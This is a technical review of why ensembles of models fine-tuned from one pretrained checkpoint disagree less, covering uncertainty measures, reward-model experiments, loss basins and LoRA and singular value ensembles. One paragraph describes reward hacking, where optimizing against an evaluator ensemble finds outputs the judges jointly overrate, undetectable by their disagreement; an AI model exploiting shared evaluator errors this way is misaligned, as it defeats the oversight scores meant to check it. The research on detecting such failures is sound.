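# Loss of ensemble diversity when members are fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint

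## Ensembles, disagreement and pretrained models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several machine-learning models that perform the same task, usually by averaging them. The combined prediction tends to be more accurate than that of a typical member. Disagreement among the members is also a useful warning of error, because if five models give five different answers to a question with one right answer, at least four are wrong. This warning works only if the members make different mistakes. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start from the same weights, so they may make the same mistakes.

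### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the deep ensemble

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from initial weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the training examples. The initial weights used to be random in most cases, but developers now train language models and many image models in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a large, general dataset. A language model usually learns to predict the next word or piece of a word at this stage. The saved weights are called the pretrained checkpoint. In fine-tuning, developers continue training from that checkpoint on a smaller dataset for one task, typically after adding a single new layer that produces the kind of output the task needs.

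Starting from a pretrained model reduces the amount of human labelling needed. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, note that an earlier project needed just under 100,000 human comparisons to teach a pretrained model to judge summaries. They estimate that 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and that starting from random weights would take far more.

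Deep ensembles were developed when networks were usually trained from random weights. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several copies of one network design from different random weights, each on the full dataset in its own random order, and averaged the copies' output probabilities. They recommended five copies. Bagging, an older technique that gives each copy its own random resample of the data, made performance worse, which they attributed to each copy seeing only about 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

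Their test on unfamiliar inputs did more to make the method known as a way to measure uncertainty. They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, then tested them on images of letters, for which no digit is correct. As the ensemble grew, its pooled predictions on the letters became less confident, while a rival method still made confident predictions on some of them. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

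Separate random starts produce this pattern because many settings of the weights fit a finite training set equally well. The data force the members to agree on familiar inputs but not on others. For example, suppose a model multiplies two input features by two weights and adds the results, and its only training example has features (1, 0) and target output 2. Training moves the first weight to 2 but leaves the second unchanged, because the second feature is zero. Every member then outputs 2 on the input (1, 0), but on the new input (0, 1) each member outputs the random value its second weight started with.

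Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general version for linear models with more weights than training examples. If the starting weights are random with variance α², the variance of the members' predictions on a new input x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce. Disagreement in this model is left-over difference in initial weights. It follows that members with the same starting weights and the same data would not disagree at all, on any input. Deep networks are not linear, and their training has other sources of randomness, so the formula is a sketch of the mechanism rather than a forecast. (Young draws a more sceptical moral from it, since the engineer chooses α and can make the disagreement as large or small as desired.)

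Experiments on real networks supported this. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared image classifiers trained from different random weights. Their final weights were nearly unrelated and their predictions differed markedly, whereas snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed in their predictions. Models sampled from the neighbourhood of one trained solution also made predictions close to that solution's, so an ensemble built around a single set of weights may lack diversity.

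The original expectation has held up unevenly. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks deep ensembles among the standard-setting methods, but finds that they carry over only partially to language models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained members barely disagreed, even on shifted data where their errors grew. Graph networks, which process data about nodes and the links between them, may be a special case, but separate random starts evidently do not guarantee disagreement.

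### Two kinds of uncertainty

The case for treating disagreement as a warning depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give 50% to each answer in both cases, but only the second uncertainty can be removed in advance, by looking the word up in a dictionary.

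Hüllermeier and Waegeman further divide epistemic uncertainty into two kinds: the learner may not know which model in its chosen family is best, and the family may not contain a good enough model. An ensemble whose members share the same design can reveal at most the first kind. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the rest invisible, because members that all make the same error don't disagree.

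"Reducible" is also ambiguous. Young constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region and carry no information about another. A million more examples from the first region would not reduce the uncertainty about the second, but one example from the right place would remove it. This uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, so the definition above has to allow for data of a different kind.

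Researchers also disagree about what counts as maximal ignorance. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain of a different answer. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its highest if the term means disagreement between models, but almost zero if it means the number of models that remain possible. Ensemble researchers use the disagreement definition almost by default, and much of the later argument depends on whether that is wise.

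### Measuring disagreement

The simpler of the two standard measures of disagreement is variance, the average squared distance between each member's probability for an answer and the members' average probability. When there are more than two possible answers, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) adds up the variances over all the answers.

The other measure is mutual information, which uses entropy. The entropy of a prediction is H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when the probability is evenly spread. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fifty-fifty prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats. For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄,

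mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m).

In words, it is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions. The first term is usually interpreted as total uncertainty, the second as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty.

Consider three members that each give a probability for "yes" on a yes-or-no question:

| Members' probabilities | Mean | Variance | Entropy of mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
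|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The top two ensembles give the same pooled answer, 0.5, so a user who saw only that number could not tell them apart. In the top row, the members' entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325 nats, which average 0.448. Subtracting this average from the entropy of the pooled answer, 0.693, leaves about 0.245. In the middle row, the difference is zero. The usual interpretation is that the top ensemble lacks knowledge, while the middle one is predicting a coin toss.

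That interpretation can fail. Three members that each answer 0.5 because they have no information about a question give the same outputs as three members that have learned that the coin is fair. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes essentially this criticism and concludes that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance. The failure is worse in the bottom row, where both measures are zero even if the right answer is "no" and all three members are confidently wrong. No formula that compares members only with one another can detect such a shared error.

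Variance and mutual information usually rise and fall together, but they weight inputs differently. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) approximates mutual information on a yes-or-no question as the variance divided by 2p(1−p), where p is the underlying probability of "yes". The same small variance therefore corresponds to about five times as much mutual information when p is near 0.95 as when it is near 0.5. Some recent work uses a third measure, geometric spread, which nearly equals mutual information when the members' predictions are close together.

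### What one checkpoint fixes

A developer can build an ensemble of fine-tuned models by pretraining several models separately and fine-tuning each, which gives a pretrain ensemble, or by fine-tuning the same checkpoint several times, which gives a fine-tune ensemble. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev et al., 2023) calls these global and local deep ensembles, respectively. Pretraining usually costs vastly more than fine-tuning, so most people fine-tune one checkpoint and accept that the members tend to settle in one region of low loss, or loss basin. In the paper's tests with ensembles of five mid-sized image classifiers, pretrain ensembles were more accurate than fine-tune ensembles by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the task.

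Gleave and Irving's procedure is a typical way to build an ensemble of fine-tuned models. Each member was a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score another model's outputs. For each member, they copied the pretrained weights, replaced the final layer with a random one, and trained the whole network on human comparisons. Each member also had its own version of the data, in which every comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all.

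Several things can still differ between members built this way:

- **The new final layer.** It starts from fresh random weights, but it is tiny. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) it held 0.0006% of the parameters of BERT, an early language model.
- **The order of the task data.** Each run can shuffle the examples differently, so the weights take a different path from the same starting point.
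- **Dropout.** This technique switches off random parts of the network during training, and each run can draw a different pattern or use a different rate.
- **The task data themselves.** Resampling gives each member a different selection or weighting of the examples. When Jain and Bates fine-tuned a small language model to sort news articles, the disagreement due to resampling was on average 0.42 times as large as the disagreement due to random seeds.

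These differences can be substantial. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* varied only the final layer and the data order, and performance still changed substantially from run to run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT with similar test scores and found that they generalized very differently. Both studies used a model that is very small by today's standards. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) examined ensembles of prediction heads, the parts of a network that produce its outputs. Heads with identical settings converged on the same predictions, and five heads with varied settings gave a better signal of epistemic uncertainty than fifteen with identical settings.

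Members fine-tuned from one checkpoint share everything fixed before fine-tuning began: the initial weights below the final layer, the pretraining data, and the order in which the network saw those data. If pretraining left a gap or a false association in the checkpoint, every member starts with it, and the task data may contain nothing to correct it. Resampling does not help. In their news experiment, Jain and Bates started all members from one checkpoint, so neither of the quantities they compared includes what a second pretraining run would have changed.

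A system that requests help when its members disagree will not request it on inputs where they all make the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider epistemic uncertainty useful for deciding when to seek human oversight on unfamiliar inputs, which are also where a gap inherited from the shared checkpoint is most likely to matter.

### Four views and four questions

Researchers have responded to this problem in four main ways. Gleave and Irving suspected that one checkpoint leaves too little disagreement to be useful, and suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. Others think one checkpoint can supply enough disagreement if the fine-tuning runs vary in the right ways. Abe and colleagues doubt that the ensemble is needed, because one larger model delivered the same benefits in their experiments. The most pessimistic view is that disagreement does not reveal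 gaps in the members' knowledge, however they are trained. Young argues this from theory, and *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) argues that disagreement collapses as models grow.

Four questions divide these views:

- How much disagreement does shared training remove? If the loss is small, or if varied fine-tuning can make it good, the expense of separate pretraining is hard to justify.
- Does a single larger model do as well as an ensemble? The answer may change with scale, and most of the early evidence came from small image classifiers.
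- Do separately pretrained models make different mistakes? They may have learned from much the same data, in which case several pretraining runs could buy less variety than their cost suggests.
- Can the disagreement that remains tell a system when to ask for help? For that purpose it has to be high on the particular inputs the system gets wrong, which is a stricter test than being high on average when the data shift.

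## The view that one checkpoint leaves too little disagreement

Gleave and Irving wanted to train reward models on fewer human comparisons. They planned to use active learning, in which people label only the examples that should teach the model most, and to choose the examples on which an ensemble disagreed. The plan failed, and they suspected the cause was that the ensemble's members were all fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

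### The reward-model experiment

The pretrained language models in this experiment had 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion weights, all small by current standards. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned them to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. They built each ensemble as already described, with random final layers and resampled data.

The main test used the 417-million-weight model and a pool of 92,858 comparisons with the human answers hidden. The researchers repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the answer to the one that a selection rule rated most informative, until they had revealed 4,096 answers. They tried three rules:

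- Choose the comparison with the highest variance among the members' predictions.
- Pick one member at random and choose the comparison to which it gives the highest reward.
- Choose the comparison on which the prediction is closest to 50%, whether or not the members disagree.

No rule led to a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did.

This result is possible even with a good disagreement signal. If all the comparisons were about equally informative, for example, no rule could have beaten random choice. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the signal directly. They trained a model on the full set of human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of this artificial data. Because they knew the true probability for every comparison, they could measure a prediction's error without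 mistaking a close comparison for a gap in what the model had learned.

Gleave and Irving ranked the comparisons by error and by variance among the members, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they match and 0 means they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.36, which they equate with explaining 13% of the variance in error. It came from an ensemble of 42 members on summaries of news articles, a kind of text that was not in the fine-tuning data. With three members the correlation was 0.25. Larger models did modestly better, and resampling the data made no significant difference.

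The pooled predictions, by contrast, were well calibrated. Summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. The ensembles estimated total uncertainty fairly well but were poor at estimating how much of it came from missing knowledge.

Gleave and Irving called their explanation speculation and did not test it. Every ensemble in the study started from a single checkpoint, so they had no pretrain ensemble for comparison. Without one, 0.36 is hard to interpret. Even a perfect measure of missing knowledge would score below 1, because a model can be right by chance on an input it has learned little about. Gleave and Irving cite an earlier project, using reward models with no pretraining, in which choosing data by disagreement helped on about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks. The contrast fits their explanation, but the tasks were also different, and they concede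 that choosing data at random may be unusually hard to beat on summaries.

They guessed from the upward trend that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough, but much of the rise in correlation from 0.25 to 0.36 could come from the variance estimates becoming less noisy. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, a variance calculated from three members has a typical error as large as the true variance. With 42 members, the typical error is about 22% of the true variance. If this explains much of the rise, the correlation would level off soon after 42 members, as one should expect if the shared checkpoint is the real problem.

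They also concluded more broadly that two ways of saving labels, fine-tuning and active learning, work against each other. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the weights stay close to a checkpoint that already contains most of what the task requires. Active learning needs members that disagree on inputs they haven't learned to predict, but members that stay close to one checkpoint also stay close to one another. Besides pretraining several smaller models, they suggested building uncertainty into pretraining itself, for instance through dropout.

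### Shared and private error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three members predict 13, 14 and 15. Their variance is 0.67, and their average, 14, is off by 4. Three other members predict 9, 10 and 11. Their variance is also 0.67, but their average is right. The variances match because variance measures how far the predictions are from their own average, not from the right answer.

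To put this generally, write the error of member m on an input x as

e_m(x) = s(x) + d_m(x).

The shared error s is the average error of all the models that fine-tuning could produce from the checkpoint. The private error d_m is what the randomness of one fine-tuning run adds. It averages zero over many runs and has variance v. For M members from independent runs, the expected values are:

- squared error of one member: s² + v
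- squared error of the members' average: s² + v/M
- variance among the members: v(1 − 1/M)

Adding members shrinks the private term in the average's error towards zero but does not change s². The variance among the members does not depend on s.

The squared error of the average exactly equals the members' mean squared error minus their variance. Krogh and Vedelsby published this rule in 1995, and *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) restates it. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it in a few lines by writing each member's error as the average's error plus the member's difference from the average, squaring it, and taking the mean over the members. The cross term disappears because differences from an average sum to zero. In the example, the members that predicted 13, 14 and 15 have squared errors of 9, 16 and 25, with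 a mean of 16.67. Subtracting their variance of 0.67 leaves 16, which is the square of the average's error of 4.

The case against fine-tune ensembles depends on where the checkpoint's own errors fall in this split. Suppose that an error t would appear after any pretraining run, and that each run adds a further error of its own, with variance u between runs. In a fine-tune ensemble, all members inherit the same run's error, so it counts as shared. In a pretrain ensemble, each member has a different one, so it counts as private. With t² = 1, u = 4, v = 1 and five members, the expected values are:

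| | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the average | t² + u + v/M = 5.2 | t² + (u + v)/M = 2.0 |
| Variance among the members | v(1 − 1/M) = 0.8 | (u + v)(1 − 1/M) = 4.0 |

A single member has an expected squared error of 6 in both columns. The pretrain ensemble is more accurate, and its members disagree five times as much. If u were close to zero, the columns would match. If t were far larger than everything else, disagreement would be a weak warning of error in both ensembles. Gleave and Irving's explanation therefore amounts to claiming that u is large compared with v, and their remedy works only if u is also large enough compared with t².

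Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a counterpart for models that output probabilities. The members' average excess loss above the lowest achievable loss equals their geometric spread plus the pooled prediction's excess loss, which contains the error the members share. Their measurements also show that disagreement shrinks in a regular way as members share more of their training.

Shared error does more damage when another system optimizes against the ensemble. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses groups of models that judge another model's outputs. A search for the output with the highest average score tends to find outputs that the judges overrate together, and these can't be detected from the judges' disagreement. The paper notes that in earlier experiments, ensembles resisted this exploitation best when their members already differed before reward-model fine-tuning.

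*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) directly measured the effect of shared weights in a model that predicts how a robot's state will change. The ensemble had five small output heads on one common network, so each member shared 89% of its weights with the others. Replacing it with five independent models improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0 on predictions 100 steps ahead, and by 1.8 on a larger set of test runs, but the spread was still not a usable error range. The heads were trained together on one task, without pretraining, so the result supports the idea that shared weights reduce disagreement but does not show how strong the effect is in fine-tuned language models.

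Ensemble members that share nearly all their weights can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze a language model with about 2 billion weights and trained ten reward heads on top of it, with 20,480 trainable weights in total. The heads still disagreed about the same answers to the same prompts, which the paper interprets as meaningful variation in the preferences they had learned. This is evidence that v is above zero, but we can infer little from it about the size of the shared error, which for these heads includes the effect of every gap in the frozen model.

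Members can also become alike without a common starting point. In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026), small models learned to imitate a larger one. Models that differed only in their random starting weights agreed almost completely, and they diverged only when they trained on different data. This suggests that different training data matters more than different random seeds, and that a new seed in pretraining may not be enough to make members disagree.

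### Loss basins

Research on the geometry of training offers a reason why fine-tuned members stay alike. Take two trained networks of the same design, with weights w_A and w_B, and construct a series of blends

w(λ) = (1 − λ)w_A + λw_B

for values of λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two networks' weights. If the loss stays low for all the blends, the networks lie in one loss basin. If it rises somewhere along the line, a barrier separates them.

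*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) turned this into a test of how much the randomness of training matters. The test involves copying a network, training the copies on the same data in different orders, and checking for a barrier between the results. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) recounts that copies made after a certain point early in training end up with no barrier between them. A pretrained checkpoint comes from a long training run, so one might expect copies fine-tuned from it to have no barrier between them either.

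Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint stay in the same low-loss region, or basin. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network pretrained on ImageNet, on photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. Interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned networks gave networks that performed about as well as the original two, and sometimes slightly better. Between networks trained from random weights, performance dropped clearly, even when both had started from the same random weights. Without pretraining, a shared starting point was therefore not enough to keep two networks in one basin. Even networks fine-tuned on different kinds of image, such as clip art and photographs, shared a basin if they started from the pretrained checkpoint.

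The fine-tuned networks were also close together in weight space. On clip art, the distance between two of them was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

The evidence that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks had fewer unshared mistakes than two networks trained from scratch, but they also made far fewer mistakes in total. Unshared mistakes made up about 16% of each fine-tuned network's mistakes, compared with about 13% for each network trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned pair did share a larger proportion of its mistakes on all five conditions. The networks trained from scratch had no pretraining, so this comparison cannot show what a second pretraining run would change.

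Language models seem to behave similarly. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically changes the weights so little that models stay in the basin of their checkpoint. This is why developers can often combine models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint by averaging their weights, although averaging would usually ruin models trained separately from scratch.

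*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception. It examined copies of BERT that differed only in the randomly initialized final layer and the order of the data, and on three language tasks it found groups with barriers between them. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, some copies relied on shared words, so they would tend to conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that "The dog was scared by the cat". Others used sentence structure. Copies with the same strategy mostly lay in the same basin, and those near the middle of a basin settled further into it as training continued. Members of an ensemble drawn from both groups would disagree on the sentences where matching words gives the wrong answer. BERT is small and old, but the finding shows that copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint do not always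 share a basin.

Basins are also an imperfect guide to disagreement, because they describe weights and not predictions. Reordering the neurons in one layer of a network, along with their connections, leaves its output the same on every input, yet there can be a barrier between the original and the reordered copy. Two networks in different basins may therefore agree completely. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes work that reorders the neurons of independently trained networks until almost no barrier remains. The reordering doesn't change their predictions, so two networks in the same basin may still disagree a good deal. Measuring how much disagreement a shared checkpoint removes requires comparing the predictions of fine-tune and pretrain ensembles.

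### Fine-tune ensembles against pretrain ensembles

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, made an early comparison of this kind on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. For each task they fine-tuned up to 60 candidate networks, then built an ensemble of at most 15 by repeatedly adding the candidate that helped most on held-out data. The average accuracies were:

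| Members | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 70.6% |
| One checkpoint, different random seeds | 74.9% |
| One checkpoint, different training settings | 75.6% |
| 15 checkpoints pretrained from different random weights | 76.5% |

Most of the improvement over a single network came without a second checkpoint, though candidate selection may explain part of it. The 15-checkpoint ensemble also used several training settings per checkpoint, so the fairest comparison is with 75.6%, a gap of 0.9 points.

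Mustafa and colleagues also used "experts", networks that specialize in different slices of the pretraining data. They made most of the experts by training a general network for two more passes over one slice, so many of the experts appear to have started from the same network. On versions of ImageNet with a distribution shift, an ensemble of experts was on average 2.2 points more accurate than an ensemble from one checkpoint with varied training settings. On the 19 tasks, the experts did about as well as the separately pretrained networks, at 76.4%. These results support the value of variety before fine-tuning, but they also suggest that this variety doesn't require pretraining each network from scratch.

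Sadrtdinov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They used five ResNet-50 checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet with labels and five pretrained on the same images without labels. They fine-tuned these on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 categories, and on SUN-397, which contains scenes in 397 categories. Every ensemble had five members. The table also includes StarSSE, their method for getting more variety out of one checkpoint.

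| Pretraining | Task | Fine-tune ensemble | StarSSE | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.39% | 97.69% |
| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
| With labels | SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.20% | 64.65% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.06% | 98.14% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 87.63% | 88.10% |
| Without labels | SUN-397 | 65.77% | 66.37% | 67.04% |

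On CIFAR-100 with labelled pretraining, a single network scored 84.47%, so the fine-tune ensemble improved on it by about half as much as the pretrain ensemble did. Varying the training settings and image distortions helped both kinds of ensemble but did not close the gap.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also measured disagreement. They took the share of images on which two members gave different answers, divided it by the higher of the two members' error rates, and multiplied by 100. On CIFAR-100 with labelled pretraining, the fine-tune ensemble scored 60.2 and the pretrain ensemble 82.6. With unlabelled pretraining, the scores were 66.3 and 80.2. Using a single checkpoint therefore reduced disagreement by about 27% with labels and 17% without.

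The gap was similar on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, where the scores with labelled pretraining were 58.7 and 79.1. The fine-tune ensemble's score barely changed, although its members' error rate rose from about 16% to 43%. Since the score is relative to the error rate, the members must have disagreed on nearly three times as many images as before, which is better than the most pessimistic reading of Gleave and Irving would suggest.

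These results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty, because an ensemble's added disagreement could fall mainly on inputs where its pooled answer is already right. Gleave and Irving measured whether disagreement tracked error, but they had no pretrain ensemble. Sadrtdinov and colleagues did, but reported only accuracy and average disagreement.

Their most direct evidence for the trade-off comes from trying to push training out of the basin with snapshot ensembling, which trains one network in cycles and saves a copy at the end of each. Every cycle begins with a high learning rate, meaning large changes to the weights at each step, and ends with a low one. Gentle cycles produced near-copies of the first network. Moderate cycles stayed inside the basin and gave the best ensembles. Aggressive cycles left it, and on CIFAR-100 with unlabelled pretraining the members then disagreed as much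 as those of a pretrain ensemble, with a score of 80.9. But their average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 82.5%, because they fitted the small task dataset too closely and lost the benefit of pretraining. The ensemble's accuracy was 85.6%, slightly lower than that of one ordinary fine-tuned network.

StarSSE was designed to avoid this decline. It fine-tunes one network in the usual way, then trains each of the other members separately, starting from that network's weights and using a higher learning rate. No member is more than one cycle away from the first, so the damage does not build up. On CIFAR-100 the disagreement score rose to between 71 and 74, and the members' accuracy hardly changed. On SUN-397 with labelled pretraining, StarSSE closed about four fifths of the gap to the pretrain ensemble. It closed less of the gap in the other cases, and on CIFAR-10 with labelled pretraining it did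 worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

On corrupted images, however, the StarSSE ensemble was less accurate than the ordinary fine-tune ensemble because its members were individually weaker, even though they disagreed more.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tried StarSSE on CLIP, a larger model pretrained on paired images and text, and StarSSE again beat the ordinary fine-tune ensemble on ImageNet. They left a pretrain ensemble out of that test because it would have taken too much compute.

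## The view that one checkpoint can supply enough disagreement

StarSSE gets more variety out of one checkpoint by changing how fast members train and where they start. Other researchers vary which parts of the network differ between members. On this view, ordinary fine-tuning produces less variety than the checkpoint could provide. If this is right, a developer could get a useful disagreement signal for a small fraction of the cost of a second pretraining run.

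Papers on these methods mostly report accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which can improve or worsen separately. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives some answers 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, the gap is 10 points. The usual detection score, called AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. Many papers base this uncertainty on the confidence of the pooled prediction rather than on disagreement between members, and even a single network can provide a confidence.

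### LoRA ensembles

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its pretrained weights. It adds a matrix product BA to a d × k weight matrix W, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A LoRA ensemble stores the pretrained weights W once and gives each member its own low-rank matrices A and B. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so every member begins with the checkpoint's predictions. The members then diverge because their A matrices started at different values.

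Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, trained LoRA ensembles from the language model Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. Their Bayesian interpretation of the method assumes a normal prior over the weights, centred on the pretrained weights. In training, this prior becomes a penalty of (λ/2)‖BA‖² on the update BA to each adapted matrix, and a larger λ keeps members closer to the checkpoint. The trained members then approximate the range of weights that remain plausible given the task data.

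Under this interpretation, a LoRA ensemble takes the checkpoint as given, so disagreement among its members reflects uncertainty about how to adapt the checkpoint, but not about whether pretraining produced the right starting point. Balabanov and Linander also could not check how close their approximation came to the exact Bayesian answer, because the standard method for finding that answer takes too much computation for language models.

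Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *ST-LoRA*, reduced the computation the method needs by saving A and B at several points in a single training run. Their models label every pixel in images of cauliflower and sweet pepper crops. They report that the saved members were competitive with full-weight snapshots in calibration and detection. Adapting the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, helped most. Developers of language models usually adapt the attention layers instead, which combine information across positions. The full-weight snapshots also came from a single run, so the result shows that LoRA loses little compared with an ensemble that may itself lack diversity.

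### Singular value ensembles

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, let members differ in even fewer numbers. Their method relies on the fact that any weight matrix can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ.

The matrix Vᵀ measures how far an input points along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Σ multiplies each measurement by its own number, called a singular value, and U turns the results into an output. The method has four steps:

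1. Decompose the checkpoint's weight matrices and freeze U and V.
2. Give each member its own copy of the singular values, changed at random by about 1%, along with its own output layer and its own bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's output.
3. Train all the members together on the task.
4. Average their predicted probabilities.

Members therefore differ mainly in how strongly they use directions that the checkpoint already contains. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each member needs 4,096 singular values, one sixteenth of the number of parameters LoRA needs at rank 8. Running the ensemble still takes one pass per member.

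The main image tests used DINO, a family of models pretrained on images without labels. Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned a small DINO model on CIFAR-100 and took the unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10. Every ensemble had four members.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1% | 6.2% | 76.6% |
| One network, singular values only | 82.6% | 1.1% | 77.6% |
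| Ordinary fine-tune ensemble | 85.4% | 3.9% | 79.2% |
| BatchEnsemble | 82.9% | 2.9% | 78.8% |
| LoRA ensemble | 88.2% | 1.1% | 82.8% |
| Singular value ensemble | 85.6% | 2.1% | 81.6% |

The LoRA and singular value ensembles beat the ordinary fine-tune ensemble in every column, but part of the gain came from the fine-tuning method rather than from ensembling. A single network with trained singular values was better calibrated than the singular value ensemble. On a texture-recognition task, the single network was 78.4% accurate, compared with 65.4% for the ordinary ensemble and 79.5% for the singular value ensemble, so the fine-tuning method accounted for about 13 of the 14 points gained. Ensembling helped more with detection, where it added 4 points to the single network's score.

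The detection scores in the table use the confidence of the pooled prediction. In a separate run, Turkoglu and colleagues tested disagreement itself:

| | Ordinary fine-tune ensemble | Singular value ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information on CIFAR-100 | 0.110 | 0.007 |
| Mutual information on CIFAR-10 | 0.354 | 0.026 |
| Detection score from mutual information | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| Detection score from pooled entropy | 81.9% | 83.9% |

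The singular value ensemble's members disagreed about 14 to 16 times less than the ordinary ensemble's, but their disagreement detected unfamiliar images equally well. Detection depends only on how a measure ranks the inputs, so even slight disagreement can work if it is higher on unfamiliar images. Disagreement also helped find mistakes on familiar images. When the researchers rejected the 30% of CIFAR-100 images with the most disagreement, accuracy on the rest was 95.1%, compared with 95.4% for the ordinary ensemble.

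This is some of the best evidence that a restricted fine-tune ensemble can give useful warnings. However, the entropy of the pooled prediction detected unfamiliar images slightly better than disagreement did, so the run does not show that users of this ensemble need to measure disagreement.

On a task with 102 kinds of flower, accuracy rose and then fell as disagreement increased. An ensemble that started without random changes to the singular values had no disagreement and an accuracy of 90.8%. Changes of about 1% raised disagreement, measured by mutual information, to 0.039 and accuracy to 94.8%. Changes of about 10% raised mutual information to 0.106, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

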